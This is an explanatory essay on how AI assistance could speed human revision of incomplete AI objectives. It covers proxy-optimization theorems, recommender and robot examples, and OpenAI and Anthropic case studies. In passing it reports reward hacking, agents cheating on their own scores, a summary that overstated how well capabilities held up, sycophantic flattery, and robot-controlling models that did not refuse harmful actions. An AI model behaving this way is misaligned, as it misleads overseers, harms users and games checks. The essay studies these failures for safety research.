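# Using AI assistance to speed up human revision of AI objectives

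## Incomplete objectives and the need to revise them

An AI system's objective is what people train or tell it to pursue. It can be a reward function (a formula that scores each outcome), a set of scoring criteria or a written rulebook. People care about many features, or attributes, of the world and of an AI system's answers. An objective nearly always omits some of these attributes, because some are hard to measure and nobody can list them all beforehand. An incomplete objective is called a proxy, or stand-in, for what people want, and the attributes it omits are called neglected attributes.

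The gaps do harm mainly because the easiest way to raise a score is often to use up something the score does not measure. The damage continues until people notice it, work out its cause and change the objective. One proposed remedy is to have other AI systems do part of this work.

### A content feed with four attributes

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a user sees, make a convenient example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine designers who care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility, the overall measure of how good a situation is for the designers, is the sum:

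U = A + B + C + D

Users have finite attention and screens have finite space. The model represents both limits with a cap on the sum of the squares:

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. So the designers tell the system to maximize the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality, which neglects diversity and community well-being.

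As an illustration that fits the cap, suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

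Utility rises during the first half of the run to 20, the highest total the cap allows, then falls and ends below where it started. The proxy score rises throughout, so a designer who watches only that score has no cue to stop. The last stretch is especially wasteful because it gives up 2 units of diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 0.14.

The rise turns into a fall because the cap applies to the squares of the attributes. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the cap, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. Early on, diversity is high and revenue is low, so giving up one unit of diversity frees enough of the cap to gain more than one unit of revenue. Later, the system has to give up more than one unit of diversity for each unit of revenue it gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same rise and fall, and the fall comes whichever two attributes the designers choose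 to measure.

### Theorem 2

The general model has L attributes, and utility rises when any of them increases. Every attribute draws on a limited resource, so once the resource runs out, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A person gives a robot (the paper's word for any AI agent) a proxy that covers J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then changes the world incrementally, using any search method, and the proxy score climbs toward its maximum.

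If this process settles in a final state, every neglected attribute ends at its floor, because the robot could trade anything above the floor for a higher score. That need not be a disaster, since some floors are tolerable. Theorem 2 covers the cases where it is one. Name any level of utility, however low. Optimizing any fixed proxy with fewer than L attributes will eventually bring utility down to that level or below it, under two conditions:

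- For every level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough push in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.
- At least one neglected attribute has a floor so low that things become that bad before the attribute reaches it.

The proof starts from the set of possible states that are at least as good as the named level. Because this set is closed and bounded, one state in it has the highest proxy score. The low floor leaves room to lower a neglected attribute slightly from there and spend the freed resource on an attribute that the proxy covers. This raises the score above that of every state in the set, so the new state lies outside it. The states with the very highest scores are therefore all worse than the named level, and a robot that keeps raising the score ends up among them.

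Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the content feed as an instance of the theorem, but the loss in the feed is limited. Under a sum-of-squares cap, pushing diversity below zero uses up the resource just as raising it above zero does, so the robot gains nothing by pushing it further down, and utility stops falling at 14.14. The loss would be unlimited only if well-being could keep falling and each drop made more clicks possible.

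### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem assumes that optimization runs to completion; a system that stopped halfway through the table would have left its designers better off. It also assumes that every attribute competes for the same resource, but some neglected attributes rise along with measured ones. For example, effort spent on reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, even if the score counts only accuracy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this in a related model, where an AI agent divides a finite budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. They still find that the unmeasured dimensions get less effort than they should, as long as some of them are imperfectly correlated with the measured ones. This result is milder than the unlimited loss in Theorem 2, and it builds on work by the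 economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort toward the tasks their employers can measure.

The theorem also would not apply to a robot that could hold every neglected attribute constant, because each gain in the proxy would then be a gain in utility. But the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has written down.

Optimizing a proxy does not always lead to loss, either. In the statistical setting of *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the true goal or in the proxy's error. If they are more common in the goal, harder optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, optimization becomes useless and then harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also acknowledges that the effect of a proxy depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

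Still, the pattern occurs in practice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for scoring answers. The model's rubric scores rose while the factual correctness, conciseness and relevance of its answers fell.

The most important assumption here is that the proxy never changes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this assumption and considers objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system reached them. It concludes that, under its conditions, a capable enough system with a fixed objective of this kind produces catastrophe, roughly an outcome far worse than an untrained system would bring about. To prevent this, designers would have to convey a prohibitive amount of information about their preferences.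 They can patch a failure once they have seen it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Limiting capability helps, and a sufficiently constrained system can do better than the starting point even with a sparse objective. The paper leaves open whether continually updating the objective would avert catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more hopeful, and prove under extra assumptions that repeated human correction can keep utility rising if the system does not change the world too fast for people to react.

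### The revision loop

People do change objectives, usually slowly. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, studied how companies had modified real recommender systems. Teams would identify a problem such as clickbait, build a classifier to detect it, and adjust the rankings. Each round took "months if not years", often started after the problem was widespread, and dealt only with problems the designers could see. A fix could also create a new problem. For example, switching from counting clicks to counting time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

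A full revision has six steps, and because the last leads back to the first, they form a revision loop:

1. Noticing: someone sees a sign of harm.
2. Understanding: people work out what the harm is and which part of the objective produces it.
3. Drafting: someone proposes a change to the objective.
4. Deciding: the overseers, the people responsible for judging the system's behavior and approving changes to its objective, accept or reject the proposal.
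5. Carrying out: engineers retrain the model, change a weight or put a new rulebook into use.
6. Testing: people check that the harm has stopped and that nothing else has become worse.

The revision delay runs from when the harm begins to when the corrected objective takes effect, so it includes the time before anyone notices the harm.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a clear example in which the harm was trivial. It traces ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the chatbot was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked to include the word "goblin" in a check of verbal tics, which showed that its use had risen by 175%. The increase did not look alarming, and the search for a cause made progress only after GPT-5.4, when the habit had grown. An optional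 "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI's staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs with and without the creatures. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and turned out to have the same habit, so the company added an instruction to suppress it. Although the habit was noticed early, the fix was delayed mostly because the problem took time to understand and GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone understood it.

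At Facebook, most of the delay seems to have come from deciding what to do. Nieman Lab (2021), a site that covers journalism, summarized internal documents on a ranking formula that gave emoji reactions, including "angry", five times the weight of a like. An employee had warned that this might favor controversial posts, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The amplification still went on for three years. Better detection would not obviously have helped, since the company already knew about the problem. When Facebook finally cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. They were also as active as before, so by that measure the trade-off in the theoretical model was absent and the company had gained nothing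 from the delay.

### What AI help could add

An assistant, in this setting, is an AI system that helps people revise the objective of another AI system. It can help with the first three steps of the loop by flagging possible neglected attributes, summarizing the evidence of harm so that overseers understand it sooner, and drafting changes to the objective. People still decide whether to adopt those changes. In the goblin case, Codex did a small part of the second of these tasks.

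Does such help shorten the revision delay, or does the assistant's own list of what matters become another incomplete proxy?

The strongest argument for using an AI assistant is that it can be useful without catching every problem or having a full account of human values. It can read far more of a system's output than any team of overseers, starting on the day the system goes into use. If within a week it finds one neglected attribute that people would have taken a year to find, it prevents most of a year's damage, and the overseers can still look for whatever it missed.

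However, the assistant was itself trained on a proxy, so it will tend to find the harms that its training prepared it to find. Suppose it persuades the designers of the content feed to add diversity to their objective. Fully optimizing A + B + C gives a utility of 17.3, which is better than 14.1, but community well-being still falls to zero. Theorem 2 holds for every J below L, so a longer but still incomplete list gives no protection once the designers stop revising it, and they may well stop if the assistant reports no further problems.

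OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company was able to reverse the update within days partly because it had an earlier version to go back to. Before launch, the automated tests had looked good and a small trial with users had gone well, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it. An AI assistant that also missed the sycophancy would have given the company another reason to overrule those testers.

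## How much delay AI assistance can remove

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated correction can keep utility rising if people make corrections soon enough and name the right attributes each time. AI assistance can plausibly make corrections come sooner, but speed does not make up for naming the wrong attributes, and it is much less clear whether AI assistance helps people name the right ones.

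### Correcting a system at regular intervals

In the interactive version of the model, a person checks on the robot at a fixed interval. At each check they know everything the robot has done so far and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. They can still name only J of the L attributes at a time.

The off switch limits the loss, so the unlimited fall in Theorem 2 no longer follows. But under Proposition 3, a person who wants the best result they can guarantee against any robot that raises its proxy score should switch it off at once and accept a gain of zero. The proof uses a robot that raises one measured attribute at a tiny rate r and lowers a neglected one at the very high rate 1/r. Its score is going up, so it is following its instructions, but for any interval between checks, however short, some value of r makes the person worse off by the next check. In the content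 feed, such a robot would severely reduce diversity for almost no extra revenue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is "efficient", meaning that it lowers a neglected attribute only to free resources for an attribute in the proxy. More exactly, it never moves to a state if another state it could reach would score at least as well while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. Real systems also waste things through bugs or clumsiness, and the guarantees do not cover that.

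With an efficient robot, what matters is the exchange rate between attributes. The model expresses it through the sensitivity of each attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the level of the attribute, U is utility and C measures how much of the shared resource the world is using. Sensitivity is roughly the utility people gain per unit of resource spent on the attribute. In the feed, every attribute adds to utility at the same rate, but raising an attribute at level x uses the shared resource at a rate of 2x, so its sensitivity is 1/(2x). Sensitivity is 0.5 for an attribute at 1 and about 0.07 for an attribute at 7, so people gain the most utility per unit of resource by raising the lowest attribute.

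Theorem 3 assumes a proxy that contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and scores them as true utility would if everything else stayed fixed. Within some neighborhood of the current state, an efficient robot that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it moves resources from attributes where they yield less to attributes where they yield more. The gain grows in proportion to how far the robot moves the state, while the error from changing sensitivities grows with the square of that distance, so the gain is larger over short enough distances.

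Proposition 4 strings these short moves together. At every check the person works out the sensitivities again and names the J highest. Utility is certain to rise between checks if

speed of the robot × interval between checks ≤ radius of the safe neighborhood

The process can continue until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

AI assistance affects this condition by shortening the interval. If help with noticing and drafting cuts the interval to a tenth, a system that was too fast for its overseers may become safe to run. But a developer could also use the shorter interval to run a system ten times faster, which would return the product on the left to its original value.

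The condition does not help a person who names the wrong attributes. To pick the J most sensitive attributes, they need to know the sensitivity of all L, including the ones they leave out. In the model they know this because they observe the whole state of the world and understand their own preferences perfectly. They are limited only in how much they can tell the robot. Real overseers often have not thought of the missing attribute at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences and the limits of human rationality to future work. They also point out that the guarantee depends on the robot not obstructing changes to its proxy.

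### The feed, week by week

To illustrate the two conditions, suppose the content feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), ad revenue and engagement quality each rise by 1 a week, and no attribute can fall below 0.

| Week | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
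| 6, plus half a day | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

The designers chose revenue and engagement because they were easy to measure. At the start these are also the two most sensitive attributes, so the choice matches Theorem 3 and needs no revision for four weeks. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal and no trade can raise utility, so the right revision is to stop optimizing. An assistant whose job is to draft better objectives may not propose this.

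The utility lost to delay grows faster as the delay lengthens. Stopping one week after the peak loses half a point, stopping two weeks after it loses 4, and waiting another half day loses almost 2 more. An assistant that cut the delay from two weeks to one would therefore save 3.5 of the 4 points, which is a strong case for speed, at least when the assistant is looking for the right things.

Now suppose the assistant can measure revenue, engagement and diversity but does not take community well-being into account. In week 4, true utility is at its maximum, but the total of the three visible attributes is only 15 and can still rise, so the assistant recommends adding diversity to the objective and continuing. When the three visible attributes reach 5.5 each, their total is 16.5, well-being has dropped from 5 to 3 and true utility is 19.5. At the end, the visible total is 17.3, well-being is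 0 and true utility has also fallen to 17.3.

The assistant could revise the objective every hour and still get the same result, because each revision uses the same three numbers. Meanwhile, well-being becomes scarcer and its sensitivity rises, so anyone who could measure it would rank it first. The designers would get a better result by stopping in week 4, but the rising total gives them a reason to continue.

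A robot that holds every unnamed attribute constant can limit the damage from this kind of blindness. In Proposition 5, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine such a robot with regular revision and have the person name the most and the least sensitive attributes at each check. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the designers could name revenue and diversity. The robot would level them at 5 each and stop, having nothing more to gain. Naming engagement and well-being next would bring the feed to 20, the best possible state, in two revisions. If the blind assistant ran this procedure with its three attributes, well-being would stay at 7 and utility would end at about 19.4. In this example, holding unnamed attributes constant is worth more than revising quickly, but it is difficult to build a robot that can do it.

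### Where the days go

Checks take no time in the model, but in a company each one requires a pass through the revision loop, and an assistant speeds up only parts of that loop. The figures below are invented for a case where AI help makes noticing, understanding and drafting ten times faster.

| Step | Days without help | Days with help |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 | 1 |
| Understanding | 4 | 0.4 |
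| Drafting | 3 | 0.3 |
| Deciding | 5 | 5 |
| Retraining and testing | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 14.7 |

Making three steps ten times faster roughly halves the total time. Even if those steps took no time, the remaining 13 days would cap the overall speed-up at 2.3 times. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

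The speed-up depends heavily on how much of the delay comes from noticing the problem. If noticing took 300 of 320 days, the same help would cut the total to about 44 days, a speed-up of more than seven times. Slow noticing is realistic, since Stray and colleagues found that teams working on recommender systems often started work on a problem only once it was widespread. With Facebook's angry-reaction weight, however, most of the delay seems to have come from deciding.

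Help with the early steps can also add work to the later ones. If an assistant flags five possible problems for every real one, overseers have to judge all five. There is also evidence that people who review with AI suggestions are no faster than people who review without them.

The benefit of halving the delay depends on how fast the system moves, as Proposition 4 implies. Suppose the feed passes its peak in week 4 and the designers need 30 days to stop it. Diversity and well-being reach zero after 14.5 days. With AI help the designers finish in 14.7 days, which ends the bad state two weeks sooner but is too late to prevent any of the fall. If the feed moved at half the speed, the same help would let them stop it at a utility of 19.4, while designers without help would still end up at 14.1.

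### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is one of the few cases with public dates for most of the steps. OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Automated tests and a small user trial look good, and some expert testers sense that something is off. OpenAI decides to launch. |
| April 24–25 | The update reaches users. |
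| April 26–27 | Staff watch early usage and feedback. By Sunday the 27th they are sure the behavior is wrong. |
| Late on April 27 | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. |
| April 28–29 | OpenAI restores the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| May 2 | OpenAI publishes an early assessment of the cause. |

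The episode lasted about five days, from the first affected users to the end of the rollback. Noticing the problem took about three days, the temporary fix a few hours, and the rollback one day. Detection was quick partly because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the number as 500 million a week. An AI assistant that read conversations from the first hour might have saved a couple of days. That would matter with so many users, but those days were a small part of what went wrong.

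The larger opportunity to save time came before launch. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's written rulebook for its models, explicitly discourages it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become a launch test. The expert testers were not looking specifically for sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone. An AI assistant could probably have filled this gap by checking the new model against every line of the Model Spec. It might have found the problem before any user did, but only because the Model Spec already covered sycophancy.

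The assistant's finding would then have gone to the same people who decided that good numbers outweighed the testers' unease. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the user trials look good, and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. Both changes would make some launches slower. That seems sensible, because waiting an extra day for a launch is much less bad for users than a day of using a harmful model.

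Rolling back to an earlier version also let OpenAI skip most of the revision loop. On April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause it. The rollback therefore ended the harm before OpenAI fully understood it. Keeping a good earlier version cuts the delay with little effort and no AI, but it works only when such a version exists and the harm is recent enough to undo.

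### Fixing failures that people can measure

AI systems have since become good at one part of the loop: finding a training method that fixes a failure with a known score. The clearest evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In that study, AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (raising a score without delivering what the score was meant to measure).

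For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and submit it to a separate program for scoring. It then posted the result where the other agents could build on it. A run lasted up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

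share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. If a method did not improve the result on every benchmark, its overall score was zero, so an agent could not gain by improving one measured attribute at the expense of another. The researchers hid another benchmark from the agents to test whether the fixes carried over.

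The gains carried over to the hidden benchmark, where the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimize, however, the result did not generalize, as one would expect from a proxy with very few attributes.

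For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is not fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Still, an agent costs far less, at roughly $4 an hour compared with roughly $150 for a researcher.

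A second experiment is closer to what a company would need. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures together in a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

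This kind of help can shorten retraining and testing, which the earlier calculation left unchanged. If that part of the hypothetical time budget fell from 8 days to 2.5 (about 60 hours), the total would drop from 14.7 days to 9.2. Deciding would then take up more than half of the total.

Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following, abilities the agents were not trying to improve. But the samples were so small that only a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted as clear. The reported methods for all ten failures passed, although instruction-following got worse in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. In its summary, Anthropic describes the fixes as not degrading capabilities. The detailed results support only the weaker claim that no capability collapsed, and ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute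 to chance. An overseer who read only the summary would have missed a decline that the researchers had measured, and the tests would not have shown damage to abilities other than these three.

Monitoring confirmed that the agents also cheated to raise their own scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to get a better score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined system could be harder to catch.

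The agents can only work on failures that have a benchmark, so Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to "well-characterized failures". Someone still has to characterize a failure before the agents can help fix it.

### Choosing between proposals

If AI does more of the fixing, overseers will spend more of their time choosing what to fix and which approach to trust. There is less evidence on whether AI can help with these choices, and most of it is discouraging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Research proposals differ from changes to an objective, but both have to be judged before there is any score to go by.

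Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements with a partner. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these judgments an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

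Some of the mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though they could test this on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.

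Being good at other tasks does not seem to be enough. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure of 77% also needs care because it applies only to clear cases. Before discussion, and at all confidence levels combined, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion raised agreement from 59% to 68% where they felt strongly confident, but not elsewhere. Part of the problem, then, is that experts often have no settled view for a model to match. Even an assistant that predicted the average expert perfectly would leave the overseers with a hard decision.

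Models do better when someone has already chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research tasks and compared how efficiently they designed experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempts to reach the same results, although the margin of error runs from a slight advantage to a fourfold one. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found something similar in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

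The evidence is mixed on whether AI is good at methods and bad at goals. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals that models wrote from the literature available in 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Matching what a field goes on to do doesn't show that the models chose well, though, since a whole field can neglect the same thing.

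AI could still improve these decisions indirectly. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that giving AI the tasks with a measurable score would free researchers to decide which scores are worth raising. That is plausible if developers use the freed time that way. But fast progress on the measured problems could make a system look safer than it is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the AI agents involved is trying to sabotage the work.

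## Finding what an objective leaves out

People can add a neglected attribute to an objective only after someone has named it. The most direct experiments on whether AI can help name one come from robotics, because a household task involves so few attributes that experimenters can hide one and check whether the assistant finds it.

The objective in these experiments is a weighted sum of features. A feature is an attribute that a program can compute as a number, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop:

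R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …

Here τ is a trajectory, the path the robot takes, φ₁(τ) is the total of the first feature along that path, and θ₁ is its weight. People usually demonstrate a few trajectories rather than set the weights by hand, and inverse reinforcement learning finds weights that make those demonstrations likely. It usually assumes that people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to e^R, which means they mostly choose good ones but make some mistakes. The objective can therefore leave out an attribute because no feature represents it, or because the demonstrations reveal too little about its weight.

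As an example, suppose a wheeled robot with an arm brings coffee to its owner's desk. Its objective covers reaching the desk and keeping the cup upright, and leaves out four things:

- The owner doesn't want coffee on the laptop.
- An old notebook on the desk looks like scrap paper but is a keepsake.
- A toddler can reach cups near the edge of the desk, where everyone in the household puts them.
- The robot's wheels wake a neighbor downstairs who works nights.

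### Teaching the attribute by hand

Early methods treated every correction as evidence about the features the robot already had. If the owner pushed the cup away from the laptop and the robot had no feature for laptops, it might infer that the owner wanted the cup higher. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) reduced such errors by having robots learn less from corrections that their features could not explain, but the robots still did not learn which features were missing.

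*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that asks for help when its objective seems to lack a feature. When a person pushes the arm, the robot estimates how well its known features explain the push, and if the estimate falls below a threshold, it requests "feature traces". To give one, the person puts a cup where the problem is worst, such as directly above a laptop, and moves it steadily to where the problem is gone. Each state on the trace should show more of the missing feature than any later state, so a trace of 39 states, the average in one experiment, yields 741 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs. The robot adds the feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to update the weight.

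On a real robot arm, this method came closer to the true objective than a neural network that learned from full demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve people with technical backgrounds who were new to the method also taught usable features in a simulator, but the experimenters had told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can teach an attribute they know only implicitly. They also acknowledge that an attribute like comfort may be too abstract to show.

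The owner of the coffee robot could teach it about the laptop and the notebook this way, because the owner can give a trace without having to name or explain what matters. But nobody would push the arm to teach the robot about the toddler or the neighbor.

### Asking a language model

Language models learn a good deal about what people usually care about, so they may be able to name the attribute without a lesson. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, tested this with a method called ALGAE, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o:

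1. The robot works out the best trajectory under its current objective.
2. The language model receives this trajectory, marked as incorrect, and a person's demonstration, marked as correct. The prompt also describes the task and lists the known features. It asks for one new feature that explains the difference.
3. The model writes code that computes the feature.
4. Inverse reinforcement learning refits all the weights to the demonstrations.
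5. The robot plans again. If the new trajectory is close enough to the demonstration, the process stops. Otherwise it repeats.

In the coffee example, the robot's best path under its original objective runs straight over the laptop, while the owner's demonstration curves around it. The model identifies distance to the laptop as the missing feature. After the objective is refitted with that feature, the robot's best path also curves around the laptop.

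Peng and colleagues hid features in small grid worlds and in a simulation of an arm carrying coffee, then moved the objects to see whether the learned objective still worked. They scored it by normalized reward, which is 0 for the worst trajectory under the true objective and 1 for the best. With the laptop feature missing, ALGAE scored 0.93. Asking the model for every relevant feature at once, without a pair of trajectories to compare, scored 0.54, and asking it to set the weights as well scored 0.61. These simpler prompts produced many irrelevant features, which made it easier to fit a few demonstrations by accident. But when the missing feature was distance to a person, ALGAE scored 0.53, no better than the prompt that also asked for weights.

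The experimenters supplied the ground truth and used it in the procedure as well as for scoring. In the simulations, step 5 measured closeness with the true features, including the one ALGAE was supposed to discover. An owner at home would have to judge by watching the robot, and would probably stop as soon as its path looked right.

The comparison narrows down the model's guesses, but it also limits them to explanations of how the robot's behavior differs from the demonstration. The owner's demonstrations end with the cup near the edge of the desk, so if the robot puts it there too, the model has no difference to explain and no reason to mention the toddler. The comparison also can't reveal concern for the neighbor's sleep, because the trajectories record positions, not sound. The notebook does create a difference, but a model that mistakes it for scrap paper may attribute the detour to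 the lamp beside it. The robot would then behave well until someone moved the lamp. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the model's expectations match what the person wants.

Current models recognize many household hazards if someone asks about them. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) tested twelve models on 91 simulated scenes in which following an instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. When asked whether the instruction was risky, ten of the twelve answered yes in more than 87% of cases. When the models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The models handled poisoning risks particularly badly. Actions such as placing medicine within a child's reach led to a hazardous result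 in 61.1% of episodes.

A developer therefore shouldn't rely on the model that controls the robot to point out a missing attribute unprompted, and should ask about hazards separately. With a direct question, a model might even flag the toddler, because the question doesn't present the demonstration as correct. But the test was easier than searching for neglected attributes, because Chang and colleagues put every hazard in view of the camera and asked a yes-or-no question. An assistant doing that search has to come up with the hazard itself.

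### Looking for inconsistent demonstrations

Demonstrations also contain a statistical clue. People who care about a feature tend to keep it steady, while a feature they neglect varies from one attempt to the next. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a method called ASQ on this idea. Suppose five demonstrations of the coffee task give these distances:

| Feature | Centimeters in each demonstration | Variance |
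|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the laptop | 10, 45, 25, 60, 15 | 442.5 |
| Height above the desk | 8, 9, 10, 9, 9 | 0.5 |
| Final distance from the edge | 4, 5, 5, 6, 5 | 0.5 |

A variance means little by itself, since some features vary more than others whatever people want. ASQ therefore simulates demonstrators who care about each feature and demonstrators who don't, and records the variance in both cases. It then considers every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable one:

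P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × ∏ P(variance of feature i | neglected or not)

The language model GPT-5.2 supplies the first term on the right by removing features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.

High variance can also mean that the person doesn't care, so the robot says it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop and requests demonstrations that focus on that distance. When ASQ refits the weights, it treats the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the laptop and the old ones mainly as evidence about everything else.

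In simulation, a demonstrator gave ten initial demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five targeted demonstrations. ASQ generally recovered the true objective faster than a method that asked about randomly chosen features, and it came close to a version that was given the right features to ask about.

The results with people were weaker. Twelve participants guided a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. Normalized reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it only asked for demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed what it would do. The gain depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues gave all demonstrations equal weight, the ones that followed an explanation also lowered the reward, by 0.017. When they used the focused weighting in all three conditions, the differences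 between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The study also tested only how the robot asked for demonstrations, since participants knew all four goals beforehand and the robot always named the right feature.

Naming a feature also had side effects. When the robot asked about distance to a person, participants paid less attention to the laptop, and the spread in the distances they demonstrated from it was more than triple that in unguided demonstrations. The request about the laptop was ambiguous, so some participants demonstrated a safe working distance while others moved the cup as far away as they could.

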